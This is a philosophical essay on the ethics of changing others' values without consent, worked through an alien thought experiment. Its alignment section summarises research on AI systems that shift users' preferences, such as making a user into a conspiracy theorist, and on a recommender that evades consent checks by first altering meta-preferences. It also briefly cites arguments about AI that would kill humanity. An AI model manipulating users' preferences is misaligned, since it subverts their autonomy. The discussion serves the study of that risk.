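Those who refuse can also still have a complaint, even if everyone who is changed consents. The gardens take many aliens to tend, so if nine in ten accept the change and stop tending them, the ones who refused lose the gardens too.

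We also don't need consent for every influence on someone's values. The elder doesn't need permission to argue in the town square. Anyone who thinks the engineer does need consent has to explain how rewiring someone differs from talking to them.

### Going round the alien's judgement

*The Right to Mental Autonomy* argues that we may change someone's thinking by rational argument but not by drugging her, because people have a right to form their attitudes in light of reasons. This right protects them against all "nonrational" interventions. Thomas Douglas, in *Protecting Minds* (2026), defends a right against some actions that alter our mental states through processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change. Altering someone's brain without her consent is the most obvious violation, but he thinks subliminal images and the randomised prizes in computer games can violate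 it too.

The elder's method works only if the aliens find his reasons convincing, so he would struggle to talk them into loving toothache. But the engineer's machine could make them love toothache as easily as dimness.

Douglas's right concerns reasons that bear on *the alteration*, so it applies even though the aliens never loved the sun for reasons. An alien can have no reason for loving the sun and still have plenty of reasons for or against ceasing to love it, and secret rewiring bypasses those. When the engineer asks first, whether the operation goes ahead depends on how the alien weighs them. This explains why the rewiring is acceptable with consent, even though the surgery itself doesn't work through reasons in either case.

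A ban on all nonrational influence would be too broad, however. Music, holidays and charming friends change what people want without giving them reasons. Exempting slight influences would not cover all these cases, because a charming friend can change someone's whole life. Douglas's more cautious claim about "some actions" fits them better, although it leaves open where to draw the line.

### Secrecy and power

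Secret rewiring is also manipulation, which raises a problem that announced rewiring doesn't. Franklin and colleagues report Colburn's view that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. A secretly rewired alien that wonders why it no longer visits the gardens will probably explain the change falsely. But an alien changed by the leaking rock is equally puzzled, so this ignorance by itself can't make the engineer worse than the rock. He is worse if he deliberately keeps the aliens ignorant.

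A different objection is about power. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that someone is dominated, and therefore unfree, if another person can interfere with her at will, even if he never does. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. An engineer who can rewrite the aliens' wants whenever he likes dominates them even before he uses the machine, and for as long as he keeps it. A rock can't dominate anyone, and the elder doesn't dominate the aliens because they can walk away.

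In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett (2015) similarly argues that a kind of freedom he calls *social autonomy* is essential to understanding what is wrong with ordinary indoctrination, and that it also explains what is wrong with more fanciful cases of manipulation. This approach has the advantage of placing the problem in the relationship between people, which is where the accident and the secret rewiring differ. But it is a stronger objection to having the machine than to using it once. If the engineer rewired everyone tonight and destroyed the machine at dawn, the domination would be over, but many people would still think the rewiring was wrong.

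### A right over one's own mind

Suppose an intruder creeps into your bedroom and injects you with a little sterile salt water, which has no noticeable effect. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) think he has wronged you, and more seriously than if he had only come in. A right to bodily integrity would explain why. In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, they ask whether the law should recognise a similar right over the mind.

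In 2014, the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed a legal right against mental interference. In passages that Douglas and Forsberg quote, they find it odd that cutting someone's hair can be a crime while deliberately causing mental suffering often isn't. Their examples of interference include a restaurant that spikes its drinks with an appetite stimulant. They also argue that if people own their bodies, they have an even stronger claim to own their minds, because the mind is more central to who a person is.

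Douglas and Forsberg add cases in which the victim benefits. A barista thinks a regular customer looks gloomy and slips a mild antidepressant into his coffee, which cheers him up for a few hours. Another thinks her customer looks wheezy and slips him a mild asthma drug. Both drugs affect the body to a similar degree, but to Douglas and Forsberg, giving the antidepressant seems more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way. In a third case, your housemate sneaks into your room and eases the pain in your sore leg by holding magnets just above your scalp. She never touches you, so it isn't obvious that she violates your right over your body.

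These cases are good evidence that a benefit doesn't excuse secretly interfering with someone's mind. They are weaker evidence about the aliens, because a few hours of better mood is a trivial gain compared with 280 points, and a right can exist and still give way when enough is at stake. Douglas and Forsberg also think Bublitz and Merkel are too quick to infer a right from the claim that governments must not alter people's minds, since governments should perhaps keep out simply because they would usually do more harm than good.

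*The Right to Mental Integrity* (Cassinadri, 2025) defines this right as protection from interference that is nonconsensual, bypasses reasoning and produces mental harm. By this definition, secretly rewiring the aliens doesn't violate the right if it harms no one, however much they would have hated the idea. The right therefore depends partly on outcomes. It also protects the mind less than the body, since the salt water violated a right over the body without doing any harm.

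In "Protecting Minds" (2026), a short article about one page of his book, Thomas Douglas suggests that interfering with someone's mind may be more wrong the more important the mental states it alters. A state can be important because many others depend on it, as a scientist's beliefs depend on her trust in the scientific method. It can also be important because its owner identifies with it. For example, you may treasure your attachment to a friend who died long ago, even if it has almost no effect on the rest of your mental life.

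On both counts, secretly removing the aliens' devotion to the gardens is probably worse than secretly removing their craving for light. They organise their days around the devotion and are proud of it. The craving may be stronger, but an alien could easily regard it as a nuisance.

Douglas imagines slipping you a drug that relieves your gloom, after which you develop a passion for model trains. He is unsure whether the importance of that knock-on effect, or of your former indifference to trains, affects how wrong it was to drug you. The engineer faces the same uncertainty if he removes only the aliens' craving and they gradually drift away from the gardens now that they feel comfortable indoors.

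### Is the rewired alien its own master?

Many people also suspect that something is wrong with the altered being itself, because its new wants don't seem truly its own. This worry is about autonomy, or self-government.

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt proposed that free will depends on how a person's desires fit together. In Taylor Cyr's summary, someone acts with free will if she wants to do something and also wants that desire to move her to act. A reluctant addict doesn't meet this condition, because he wants the drug but wishes that desire didn't move him. Cyr calls the account "structuralist" because it depends only on the structure of a person's mind when she acts.

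An engineer who makes the aliens love the dark could also make them glad to love it, rather than leave them wishing they didn't, and they would then pass Frankfurt's test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explain, Frankfurt later came to rely on a person's "satisfaction" with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance towards them. His revisions don't change the result, because the engineer can remove those feelings too.

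Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He thought that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character and then leaves her alone, she is responsible for what she does, but that if the manipulator keeps adjusting her from moment to moment, she is only his puppet.

Frankfurt's test tells us whether the alien governs itself after the operation. But the alien also governed itself before the operation, by wants that it endorsed, and the engineer overrode them. A follower of Frankfurt can still condemn him for that, though she can't find anything wrong with the alien he produced.

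Alfred Mele thinks there is something wrong with such a being. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he describes Ann, a philosopher who works extremely hard because of values she has developed over many years. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but more easygoing. Their dean wants more publications, so he secretly has Beth brainwashed, and she wakes up with Ann's values. The two women now have the same priorities and are equally wholehearted about them. Yet Ann seems to run her own life, while Beth seems to be living by the dean's plan. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) uses Beth's case against the view that endorsing a desire is enough for responsibility. Some philosophers reply that responsibility also requires a history free of manipulation.

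Mele's own explanation is that the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life. John Christman proposes a different historical test. Roughly, a person is autonomous with respect to a value if she wouldn't feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it. The test correctly implies that a man who is horrified to learn that a cult planted his ambitions is not autonomous with respect to them. Its result for the aliens is less clear, because the engineer can make them delighted to learn how they were rewired. Christman requires that nothing distort the person's reflection, so the result depends on whether delight that the engineer installed counts as a distortion. It surely should, but anyone who says so is relying on where the delight came from and no longer on whether the alien feels alienated.

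Accidental changes to a person's values pose a problem for historical tests. Suppose a freak lightning strike, instead of a dean, had given Beth her new values. She seems no more autonomous than if the dean had done it. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes such cases, in which a natural force replaces the manipulator, as the standard difficulty for views that focus on the manipulator. The main rivals to these views are bypassing views like Mele's, which treat the dean and the lightning alike.

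Bypassing views are more convincing about Beth's condition, but for the same reason they can't explain why what the dean did is worse than the lightning. One theory doesn't have to explain both, because whether Beth now governs herself depends on what happened to her mind, while whether somebody wronged her depends on what the dean did.

### Nobody chose their first values

If a being lacks autonomy because its values came from a process it didn't control, then everyone lacks autonomy. The aliens got their old values from evolution and upbringing, and they didn't approve those either. It's unclear why values shaped by an engineer would be any less their own than values shaped by natural selection.

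Nobody has managed to choose their own first values, and it is hard even to imagine doing so. In Greg Egan's story *Reasons to Be Cheerful* (1997), a man who has lost the ability to enjoy anything receives a brain implant that lets him set how much pleasure he takes in each thing. He can now choose his own tastes, but he has very little basis for choosing them.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* replies that autonomy doesn't require being the ultimate source of one's values, only being able to assess them critically. By this standard, ordinary people count as autonomous, but so does the rewired alien, because the engineer left its intelligence intact.

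Mele's approach separates the two cases better. He considers whether something bypassed capacities that the person already had, and he doesn't require that anyone choose her values from nothing. A newborn can't yet assess any values, so its first ones don't bypass such a capacity. An adult alien could have considered the change, but the engineer prevented it from doing so.

Some philosophers think the regress should worry us more than this. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* describes a dispute about why manipulated people strike us as unfree. Incompatibilists, who hold that nobody is free if earlier causes determine everything they do, think we are reacting to a lack of ultimate control. Many of their opponents think we are reacting to the damage manipulation does to a person's capacities. If the incompatibilists are right and earlier causes determine everything, Ann is no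 freer than Beth. If their opponents are right, a rewiring that damages nothing shouldn't trouble us.

Neither result would show that the engineer did nothing wrong. People who deny free will still think it is wrong to break into someone's house, and they can think the same about changing her values without her consent. The aliens' complaint is that they wanted to keep caring about the gardens, wherever that wish came from, and were changed without being asked. It doesn't depend on the claim that the regress threatens, which is that their old wants were authentic in a way the new ones aren't.

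### Thanking the engineer

The morning after the engineer secretly rewires the aliens, they learn what he did and thank him. Can their later approval replace the consent he never sought?

Approval normally counts as evidence because people can withhold it. Suppose you think a treatment is equally likely to be good or bad for people. If patients approve of good treatments 90 per cent of the time and of bad ones 30 per cent of the time, one patient's approval should raise your confidence that the treatment is good to 75 per cent. But a competent engineer can make the aliens always approve, whether the change is good or terrible, so their approval should leave your confidence at 50 per cent.

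If the engineer leaves the aliens alone and later tells them that he nearly altered them, they will thank him for holding back. They would be equally pleased afterward with either choice, so he can't use their approval to decide.

The engineer who rewires the alien differs from a parent who makes a reluctant child learn to read, because the alien's gratitude exists only if the engineer operates. St. Jules accepts that people can be wrong about what is best for them when they misjudge the consequences, discount attitudes they will later have, or neglect some of their present feelings. In those cases it can be right to disagree with them, based on attitudes they already have or will have anyway.

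St. Jules's distinction doesn't quite fit the child, since her love of books may also exist only because somebody taught her. But her later approval is more convincing because the lessons didn't guarantee it. Plenty of adults, for example, resent the piano lessons their parents forced on them.

Later approval is also evidence that the change served the aliens well if it comes from values the engineer left alone. Suppose he removes only their craving for light. If they still love the gardens and report that they tend them better now that they aren't miserable, they are judging the change by a standard they held before it. Their approval still isn't permission, which somebody has to give before the operation.

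### Whose values should judge?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They focus on AI systems that change the preferences of the people they serve, but the mathematics applies to any influencer. In an ordinary decision model, one fixed function scores each step. In theirs, the score also depends on the person's current "cognitive state" (her preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the influencer's actions can change. Somebody therefore has to decide which state's scoring to use at each step before adding up the scores over time.

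Their simplest example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob never wants to see it now, but he would always want to see it once he became a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure scores -100 by his present values, and each later one scores +100 by his new values. The total is 0 after two exposures and positive from the third onwards.

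Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. The table applies them to Bob, starting from his present values and looking at least three steps ahead. The results are the same for the aliens under two assumptions. The first is that the only choice is between rewiring them and leaving them alone. The second is that, by their old values, the rewired life scores -200 because they abandon the gardens, while the unaltered life scores -120.

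| Standard | Which values do the scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those held at each moment | Influence |
| Final | Those held at the end | Influence |
| Initial | Those held at the start | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts | Those that would have developed without the influencer | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | Those held at each moment, but the influencer may not alter their natural course | Leave alone |
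| Myopic | Those held now, looking only one step ahead | Leave alone |
| Privileged | One set picked out as correct | Depends on the set |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have must rate the policy at least as good as inaction | Leave alone |

The final standard, a mathematical version of later approval, is the most permissive. It favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist even when there is only one step to consider.

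The initial standard protects Bob, but it would also hold him to the values he started with. If he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would favour keeping him one and pulling him back whenever he began to have doubts. It can even make people miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate living as one. Under the initial standard, an assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there.

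Natural development has some appeal as a compromise because it lets people grow, but "natural" here means only "without the influencer". If the rock is about to leak anyway, the aliens' values will naturally shift towards dimness. On this view, the engineer should then start serving the new values, whatever the aliens think of the leak. It is hard to see why what the engineer should do depends on whether a rock leaks.

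The last standard in the table permits influence only when every version of the person agrees that it is at least as good as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues propose choosing a policy that passes this test and under which no version could do better without another doing worse. For the aliens, this might allow the engineer to remove the craving for light while the gardens survive. But often only inaction passes, as with Bob, and that can leave people in a bad situation. The standard also gives a veto to versions of a person that nobody wants to become.

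Carroll and colleagues found that they could make the influence seem welcome by describing the same scores differently. This is strong evidence that the scores leave out something important. Two changes can have identical scores at every step even if one comes from good teaching and the other from a drug slipped into someone's coffee.

### Preferences about how one changes

The missing information may be people's preferences about whether and how their own values change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model captures such preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting people score changes from one set of values to another. An alien could then give a high score to changing its mind after an argument and a very low score to ending up with the same views after secret surgery.

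People often want their preferences to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* gives the example of one of its two authors, who dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them because he feels he is missing out. He would presumably welcome a friend's good mushroom risotto.

The same paper proposes asking people whether they are comfortable with a change in their preferences before making a recommendation that would cause it. It compares this to film ratings, which warn viewers what they are about to see. But it acknowledges that a system could get around this safeguard by first altering people's preferences about change, much as Zinke's engineer does.

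To close this loophole, the engineer must follow the preferences about change that the aliens had before he or anyone else tampered with them. This resembles the initial standard, but it allows the aliens' wants to change. An alien that is happy for argument and experience to change its mind can come to hold whatever values they lead it to.

However, Franklin and colleagues note that a weak preference about one's own desires shouldn't automatically override a strong desire. An alien that is in agony and vaguely dislikes the idea of surgery probably has more reason to accept the operation than to refuse it. The alien can work that out for itself if the engineer explains the choice.

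Some beings can neither consent to a change in their values nor refuse it. A hen or a newborn, for example, has no view about how its wants should change. Whoever alters them has to justify the change in some other way.

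## Why object, if values change anyway?

Nobody consents to the first values they get from evolution and upbringing, and adults rarely consent to the ones that replace them. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* points out that many people who were fairly indifferent to having a child come to value the child above almost everything else once it arrives. Research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that emigrants' values shift to fit the society they have joined. If none of this wrongs anyone, it is hard to see why an engineer wrongs the aliens by changing their values on purpose.

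That argument is inadequate as it stands. A poisoner can't defend himself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. Likewise, people who object to the engineer's methods can say that he chose to change the aliens' values, whereas no one chose the changes that evolution caused.

An objection to the *result* is harder to defend. Suppose the engineer stays away, and over three centuries the aliens' descendants lose interest in the gardens and come to like the dark. This is *drift*, a change in values that nobody plans. Anyone who condemns the engineer because the gardens are gone should be equally sorry about the drift.

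### Would our ancestors have stopped us?

Robin Hanson, the economist whose blog first carried *Three Worlds Collide*, argues that people fear changed successors for reasons that would also condemn their own descendants. He is mostly answering people who worry about artificial intelligence, but his argument works without it. Hanson's *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) starts from three assumptions:

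- Human cultures can differ enormously, as anthropologists have found.
- Over the past 100,000 years they have changed a great deal, roughly in step with technology and the economy.
- Technology and the economy will probably change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so.

If so, our descendants will soon have values very unlike ours, even if nobody ever builds a thinking machine.

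Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, uses this against a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In Hanson's summary, they argue that a mind's training tells us little about what it will want later, so we can't predict what powerful AIs will want, and most of the things they could want would lead them to kill us. Hanson replies that the same reasoning covers any descendants whom selection or training has changed. If we divide future creatures into a small "us" and a much bigger "them", the reasoning implies that we can't predict what "they" will want either, and so should prevent them from existing, even if they are our great-grandchildren.

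Past generations could have reasoned this way about us. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a debate in which Hanson lists what ancient people would dislike about the present: we have dropped their gods, we talk back to authority, and we care more about romance than about devotion to the family. Hanson thinks most people would have voted against such changes if they had foreseen them, but we are glad they didn't get to.

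In his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this gladness is a poor test. Almost anyone created with some set of values will be glad that nobody steered towards different ones. If we carelessly brought about a future full of beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered. The rewired aliens' thanks to the engineer are a poor test for the same reason.

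Carlsmith suggests asking instead whether the ancient Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't made us more like them. Perhaps Aristotle would have agreed that slavery is wrong if someone had explained why. In that case, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he thinks arguments have had little to do with how values change. Suppose the Greeks would be horrified by us even after full reflection. If we follow their example and leave the future alone, we should expect to be horrified by our own descendants, and Carlsmith asks why that would be good.

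The Greeks might not be horrified. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who debated Hanson on what ancient people would dislike, guesses that they would accept most of our values after a temporary shock. For example, someone who worshipped Apollo for practical reasons wouldn't mind stopping once there was nothing to gain. Hanson answers that ancient people mostly didn't see their attitudes to marriage, children, war and death as practical.

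The sun-loving aliens could probably accept descendants who no longer craved light, since they want light only for as long as they crave it. They would find it much harder to accept descendants who let the gardens die.

### What Hanson does not conclude

Citing Hanson in the engineer's defence would be a mistake. In a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson (2012) worries about "value totalitarians", who would control everything related to values to prevent unwanted change. He notes that we teach values to children but recoil from the idea of brainwashing them so thoroughly that they can't question what they were taught. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he wants our successors to be free to choose what they become. An engineer who decides what the aliens will want is much closer to the people Hanson criticises than to those he defends. Still, Hanson concedes that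 value totalitarianism is among the options people should consider.

Hanson worries about drift too, and his post *Fear Change* ends with the warning "Beware value change." It points out that a village can test a new way of fishing by counting the fish, but norms are much harder to test, because whole communities share them and may have to grow or die before anyone learns whether the norms work. Hanson suspects that over the last few centuries campaigners have changed values faster than such trials could weed out the mistakes, so that cultures have been drifting into habits that don't suit their circumstances.

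These positions are consistent, because Hanson distrusts both a central power that stops values from changing and changes that nobody has tested. He mostly wants values to be adaptive, meaning that they help a lineage or culture last and spread. He argues in the Quillette essay that natural selection favours instincts to side with one's descendants, even if they are very strange. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects, in Lantz's paraphrase, that only moral reasoning, not evolution, can show whom we *should* side with. This seems right. Loving dimness may well be more adaptive on a dim planet, but that doesn't settle whether the aliens should give up the gardens.

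Hanson himself says it is unclear which causes of our values we should stand by. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* quotes a post in which he sets out two extremes. A person could embrace every accident that shaped her, or she could embrace only what helps her descendants win at natural selection and reject the rest as random error. An alien at the first extreme would keep its love of the sun, while one at the second would drop the gardens as a waste of effort. Most people are somewhere in between, and they can't tell whether to keep a want just from knowing where it came from.

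Hanson also doesn't claim to know that the future will be good. In Lantz's paraphrase, he finds such judgements very hard to make and wants to bet against the people who would stop change, which isn't quite the same as being confident that they are wrong.

### The reversal test

People may also object to the engineer simply because they prefer things as they are. In one well-known experiment, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had, although they had received it arbitrarily. Psychologists call this tendency *status quo bias*. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect it in *The Reversal Test* (2006):

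1. Take a quantity that someone proposes to change, where the change strikes people as bad overall. Bostrom and Ord's main example is raising human intelligence.
2. Consider changing the same quantity in the opposite direction. Most people think that lowering human intelligence would be bad too.
3. Anyone who rejects both changes seems to think that the present level is about the best there is. That would be quite a coincidence, so she owes an explanation.
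4. If she can't give one, she should suspect that she is biased towards the status quo.

She may well have an explanation, such as that evolution has already tuned the quantity or that switching would do more harm than good. The evolutionary explanation fails on the dim planet, because evolution tuned the aliens' love of sunlight to a star that has since dimmed.

We can apply the test by imagining an equally dim planet whose inhabitants have always loved dimness and never had gardens. We wouldn't rewire them to want sunlight, since each inhabitant's well-being would fall from +160 to -120. But that misery is enough to explain our refusal, so the refusal is little evidence about whether we are biased.

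In a fairer version of the test, nobody is miserable. Suppose sun-lovers live under a bright sky and dimness-lovers under a dark one, all at +4 a year. An engineer offers to swap a species' wants and its lighting together, leaving everyone at +4. Most people would probably refuse on behalf of both species. Their refusal need not come from bias, because each species wants to keep its values, and a rule of respecting that wish treats the two alike. The test does challenge someone who thinks the love of sunlight is simply better to have, because she should be keen to convert the dimness-lovers. If she isn't, she probably doesn't believe it.

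The test also asks only about overall consequences. It can't embarrass anyone whose complaint is that the engineer didn't ask.

Bostrom and Ord have a second version, the *double reversal test*, for people who explain their resistance to change by pointing to things like the difficulty of switching. In this version, poison in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly cancel the effect. Surely we should use it. Years later the poison disappears, and the therapy will now make people more intelligent than they have ever been. If nobody would want to undo the therapy then, we have a strong reason to think it would have been good even without the poison.

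Now suppose that a pollen strengthens the aliens' craving for light, and the engineer, at their request, permanently weakens the craving by the same amount. When the pollen blows away, the aliens crave light less than they ever have. Hardly anyone would want to restore the full craving under a dim sky, so weakening it was probably a good idea all along.

The case of the gardens is different. Suppose the pollen had instead made the aliens besotted with the gardens, and the engineer's remedy eventually left them caring less than before. Many people would want to restore the old devotion. Attachment to the status quo can't be their only reason, because by then the status quo would be indifference.

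### Lewis and the conditioners

The novelist and literary scholar C. S. Lewis gave a reason to single out the planner. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he imagined a generation that knows enough about heredity and psychology for a few of its members, whom he called the conditioners, to decide what all later generations will value. Lewis thought this kind of progress, which people call humanity's power over nature, amounted to some people's power over others: "Each new power won by man is a power over man as well." Later generations might have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would already have decided how those generations would use them.

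Parents and teachers shape values too, but Lewis thought they had traditionally done it in a different spirit. A Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country, and who believes it, is passing on a standard that also binds him. Lewis compares him to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who doesn't believe it, but thinks patriotic sons are useful, is more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis called the shared standard the *Tao*, by which he meant an objective moral law that every culture has roughly recognised. Conditioners who have stopped believing in it have only their own wishes to guide them.

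Lewis objects mainly to the process. He also predicts a bad outcome, in which the conditioners end up serving their own pleasure, but he would object even if everyone enjoyed the result, because the conditioners would still be ruling over later generations. This objection doesn't apply to drift, because a leaking rock has no wishes to impose on anybody. Lewis could still regret a drift away from the Tao, but only because people would be losing sight of the truth.

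Carlsmith takes the worry seriously but thinks Lewis argues for it sloppily. By Lewis's reasoning, every parent is a tyrant if there is no objective moral law. A small child doesn't yet have settled values for a father to consult, so whatever the father teaches comes from his own will. Lewis says almost nothing about what people should do then. And even if everything would be tyranny without an objective morality, that isn't evidence that morality is objective.

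Carlsmith also rejects the idea that choosing another being's character makes that being less free. Suppose you create Bob, knowing that he will love joy, and give him a machine that can make either joy or paperclips. He will choose joy, but he can think about it for as long as he likes, nobody is threatening him, and he acts on his own motives, as everyone else does. Carlsmith accuses Lewis of confusing this case with breaking into the house of someone who already loves paperclips and altering her brain while she sleeps. The intruder overrides wishes she already has, whereas Bob had no wishes to override before you created him.

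Carlsmith thinks we can still object to some ways of changing people's values if we give up the Tao, because we can still care about consent, about whether someone understands what she is getting into, and about how the influence works. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. He also thinks it would be wrong to pin people down and force values into their brains even if morality were objective and those values were the true ones.

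Lewis's objection is narrower after Carlsmith's corrections, but it still applies to the secret rewiring. The engineer replaces the aliens' wishes with ones he picked, and the objection holds even if he sincerely believes that dimness is objectively better.

### Losing one part of what matters

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) objects to the outcome, claiming that a future that doesn't inherit human morals in reliable detail will contain almost nothing of worth. He argues that what we value has many parts, and losing just one can ruin the rest. He imagines a mind that has nearly all our values but lacks our dislike of repetition, so it replays one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind wants the feeling of discovery or friendship but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything or has any friends. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so no one enjoys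 them.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that not every loss does this much damage. The aliens could lose their love of sunlight and still have curiosity and friends. But suppose the engineer accidentally removes their capacity for boredom as well. An alien might then spend forty years happily watching the same shadow cross the same wall. It would still score +4 a year, because the score counts only the wants it still has. An engineer therefore has good reason to be cautious, since he may not know which wants the others depend on.

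If Yudkowsky is right, letting values drift is at least as dangerous as designing them. Natural selection isn't directed at anything we care about, and he compares leaving the future to itself with letting go of a steering wheel. Carlsmith points out that anyone who cares about the future and expects drift to make it worthless has a reason to exert *more* control over later values. People could do this without freezing today's opinions, by leaving room for changes they would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith is still uncomfortable about steering other people's values, and he thinks Hanson is right to draw attention to that discomfort.

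Hanson doubts that value is so rare. He suspects that joy is common among minds, that we can learn at least something about a mind's later wants from its training, and that people may have a long time to respond to what changed successors do. Yudkowsky's own novella *Three Worlds Collide* also provides some counter-evidence. Its introduction appeared a day after the essay, which a later discussion thread dates to 29 January 2009. The novella's Superhappies inherited nothing from human morals, yet they are curious, affectionate and appalled by suffering, and many readers preferred their way of life. A novella can't prove that such aliens are likely, but Yudkowsky evidently found them easy to imagine. He could answer that evolution may give separate species some of the same feelings, which a badly designed artificial mind would lack.

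Yudkowsky admits that he judges the future by human values, because he thinks we have no other standard for improvement. A sun-loving alien can likewise judge a planet without gardens to be worse by its own values. This gives the alien a reason to resist the change, but it gives the engineer no reason not to make it unless he cares about the gardens or about what the alien wants.

### Keeping what already exists

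The political philosopher G. A. Cohen openly defended a bias towards the status quo. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he argued that we have reason to keep a valuable thing because it is *that* thing, even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. On this view, someone who would scrap a fine old building whenever a slightly finer one was available values only the value that buildings contain, not the buildings themselves. Cohen also thought that people may cherish things because of their own connection to them, and that we should accept some things as given instead of reshaping everything to suit ourselves. He was a socialist who did not want to conserve injustice, and he allowed that a large enough improvement can justify a loss.

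Cohen's view gives the objector a reply to Bostrom and Ord. A follower of Cohen would refuse to turn sun-lovers into dimness-lovers, or dimness-lovers into sun-lovers, because either change would destroy something valuable that already exists. She doesn't need to claim that either way of life is the best possible.

Her reason to keep valuable things is about the outcome, so it counts against drift too. A tradition is lost whether people neglect it or someone abolishes it, and people mourn dying languages that nobody set out to destroy. The idea of accepting what is given is closer to an objection to how the change happens, because it criticises the wish to remake everything, and drift involves no such wish.

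Cohen's view gives a much stronger reason to keep the devotion to the gardens than to keep the craving for light. Generations of aliens have cared for the same gardens, and that practice might be worth keeping for its own sake even if the gardens matter only because somebody wants them. Pining for a sun that won't return doesn't seem valuable. Even the devotion may not be worth 280 points to each alien, but an engineer could avoid that trade by removing only the craving.

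### Leaving it to drift

Someone who distrusts engineers might prefer to let the aliens' values change by themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is often wise, since nature can't dominate anyone and is in some ways less frightening than a dictator. But he denies that it is always better. Unplanned processes gave us smallpox and parasitic wasps, and if one group declines to influence the future, others will still influence it.

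Drift can also be slow. Suppose each generation of aliens lives for forty years under the dim star, and each scores one point a year more than its parents as the old wants fade. The first generation scores -3 a year, the seventh scores +3, and only the eighth reaches +4. The lifetime totals for one alien from each of the first seven generations add up to 0. They would have added up to 1,120 if all seven had lived at +4 from the start. The first three generations would have lives below zero, though the engineer could have made the change overnight.

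In return, nobody overrides a living alien's wishes, and the aliens have time to notice what is happening. In the fourth generation, when the dark no longer bothers them much, they might see that the gardens are neglected and start teaching their children to tend them.

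## Is it different when the values are set before birth?

The engineer could leave every living alien as it is and edit only embryos, so that the next generation grows up loving dimness and never cares about the gardens.

The rewired aliens' strongest complaint was that they had wanted to keep caring about the gardens and nobody asked them. An embryo doesn't want anything yet, so a child whose values were edited before birth never has this complaint. The child also hasn't abandoned a commitment, so the ruined gardens can't count against its life as they might against a rewired adult's.

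Its parents may well have a complaint. They are devoted to the gardens and presumably hope their children will take over the work. If the engineer edits the embryos in secret, he wrongs the parents much as a fertility clinic would if it secretly altered a couple's embryos. But a parent's refusal for a child carries less weight than an adult's refusal for herself, and courts often overrule parents who refuse a blood transfusion for a small child. Parents who insist on a sun-loving child for the sake of the gardens are choosing forty bad years for that child.

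### Editing a child and choosing one

Suppose a natural mutation makes a few embryos develop into beings that love dimness. The engineer could then get the generation he wants by choosing which embryos develop, without editing any of them.

| What the engineer does | Who lives | Total | Is that alien better off than it would have been? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A lover of sunlight | -120 | No |
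| Edits the embryo | The same alien, loving dimness | +160 | Yes, by 280 |
| Chooses another embryo | A different alien, loving dimness | +160 | No, because it would not have existed |

The difference between editing and choosing matters because of the *non-identity problem*, which Parfit made famous. An act can seem wrong because of the life a future person will lead, even though that person would never have existed without it. Steve Petersen's *Designing People to Serve* illustrates this with a fairy tale. A miller's daughter promises her first child to Rumpelstiltskin, and because of that promise she marries the king. If she had refused, she would have had a different first child, or none. So if the child would rather live with Rumpelstiltskin than not live at all, the promise has made nobody worse off, although it still seems dreadful.

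On the dim planet, a child with a total of -120 could complain about being created at all. To remove that complaint, suppose the star is slightly brighter, so that an alien who loves sunlight scores +1 a year, or 40 in a lifetime. If an engineer could edit a sun-loving embryo to love dimness but doesn't, that alien gets 40 when it could have had 160. If an engineer instead picks a sun-loving embryo over a dimness-loving one, the resulting alien also gets 40, but it has lost nothing, because the life worth 160 would have gone to a different alien.

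Petersen mentions a plausible explanation for why the choice may still be wrong: an act can be wrong because it produces less well-being than an alternative, even if it harms nobody in particular. This would give the engineer a reason to choose the dimness-loving embryo, but the reason would be that doing so makes the world better, not that he owes it to any child.

### Can a designed person be the designer's equal?

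The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to designing children even when they would have good lives. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argued that parents who choose a child's genetic traits threaten her sense of being the author of her own life and her standing as their equal. A daughter can question and eventually reject what her parents taught her, but not the genes they chose for her, and she could never have chosen their genes. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can safely assume that the child would agree.

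That exception might cover the craving for sunlight, which would bring the child little but misery. The exception is harder to apply to the gardens, because a child who grew up tending them might well have been glad to care about them.

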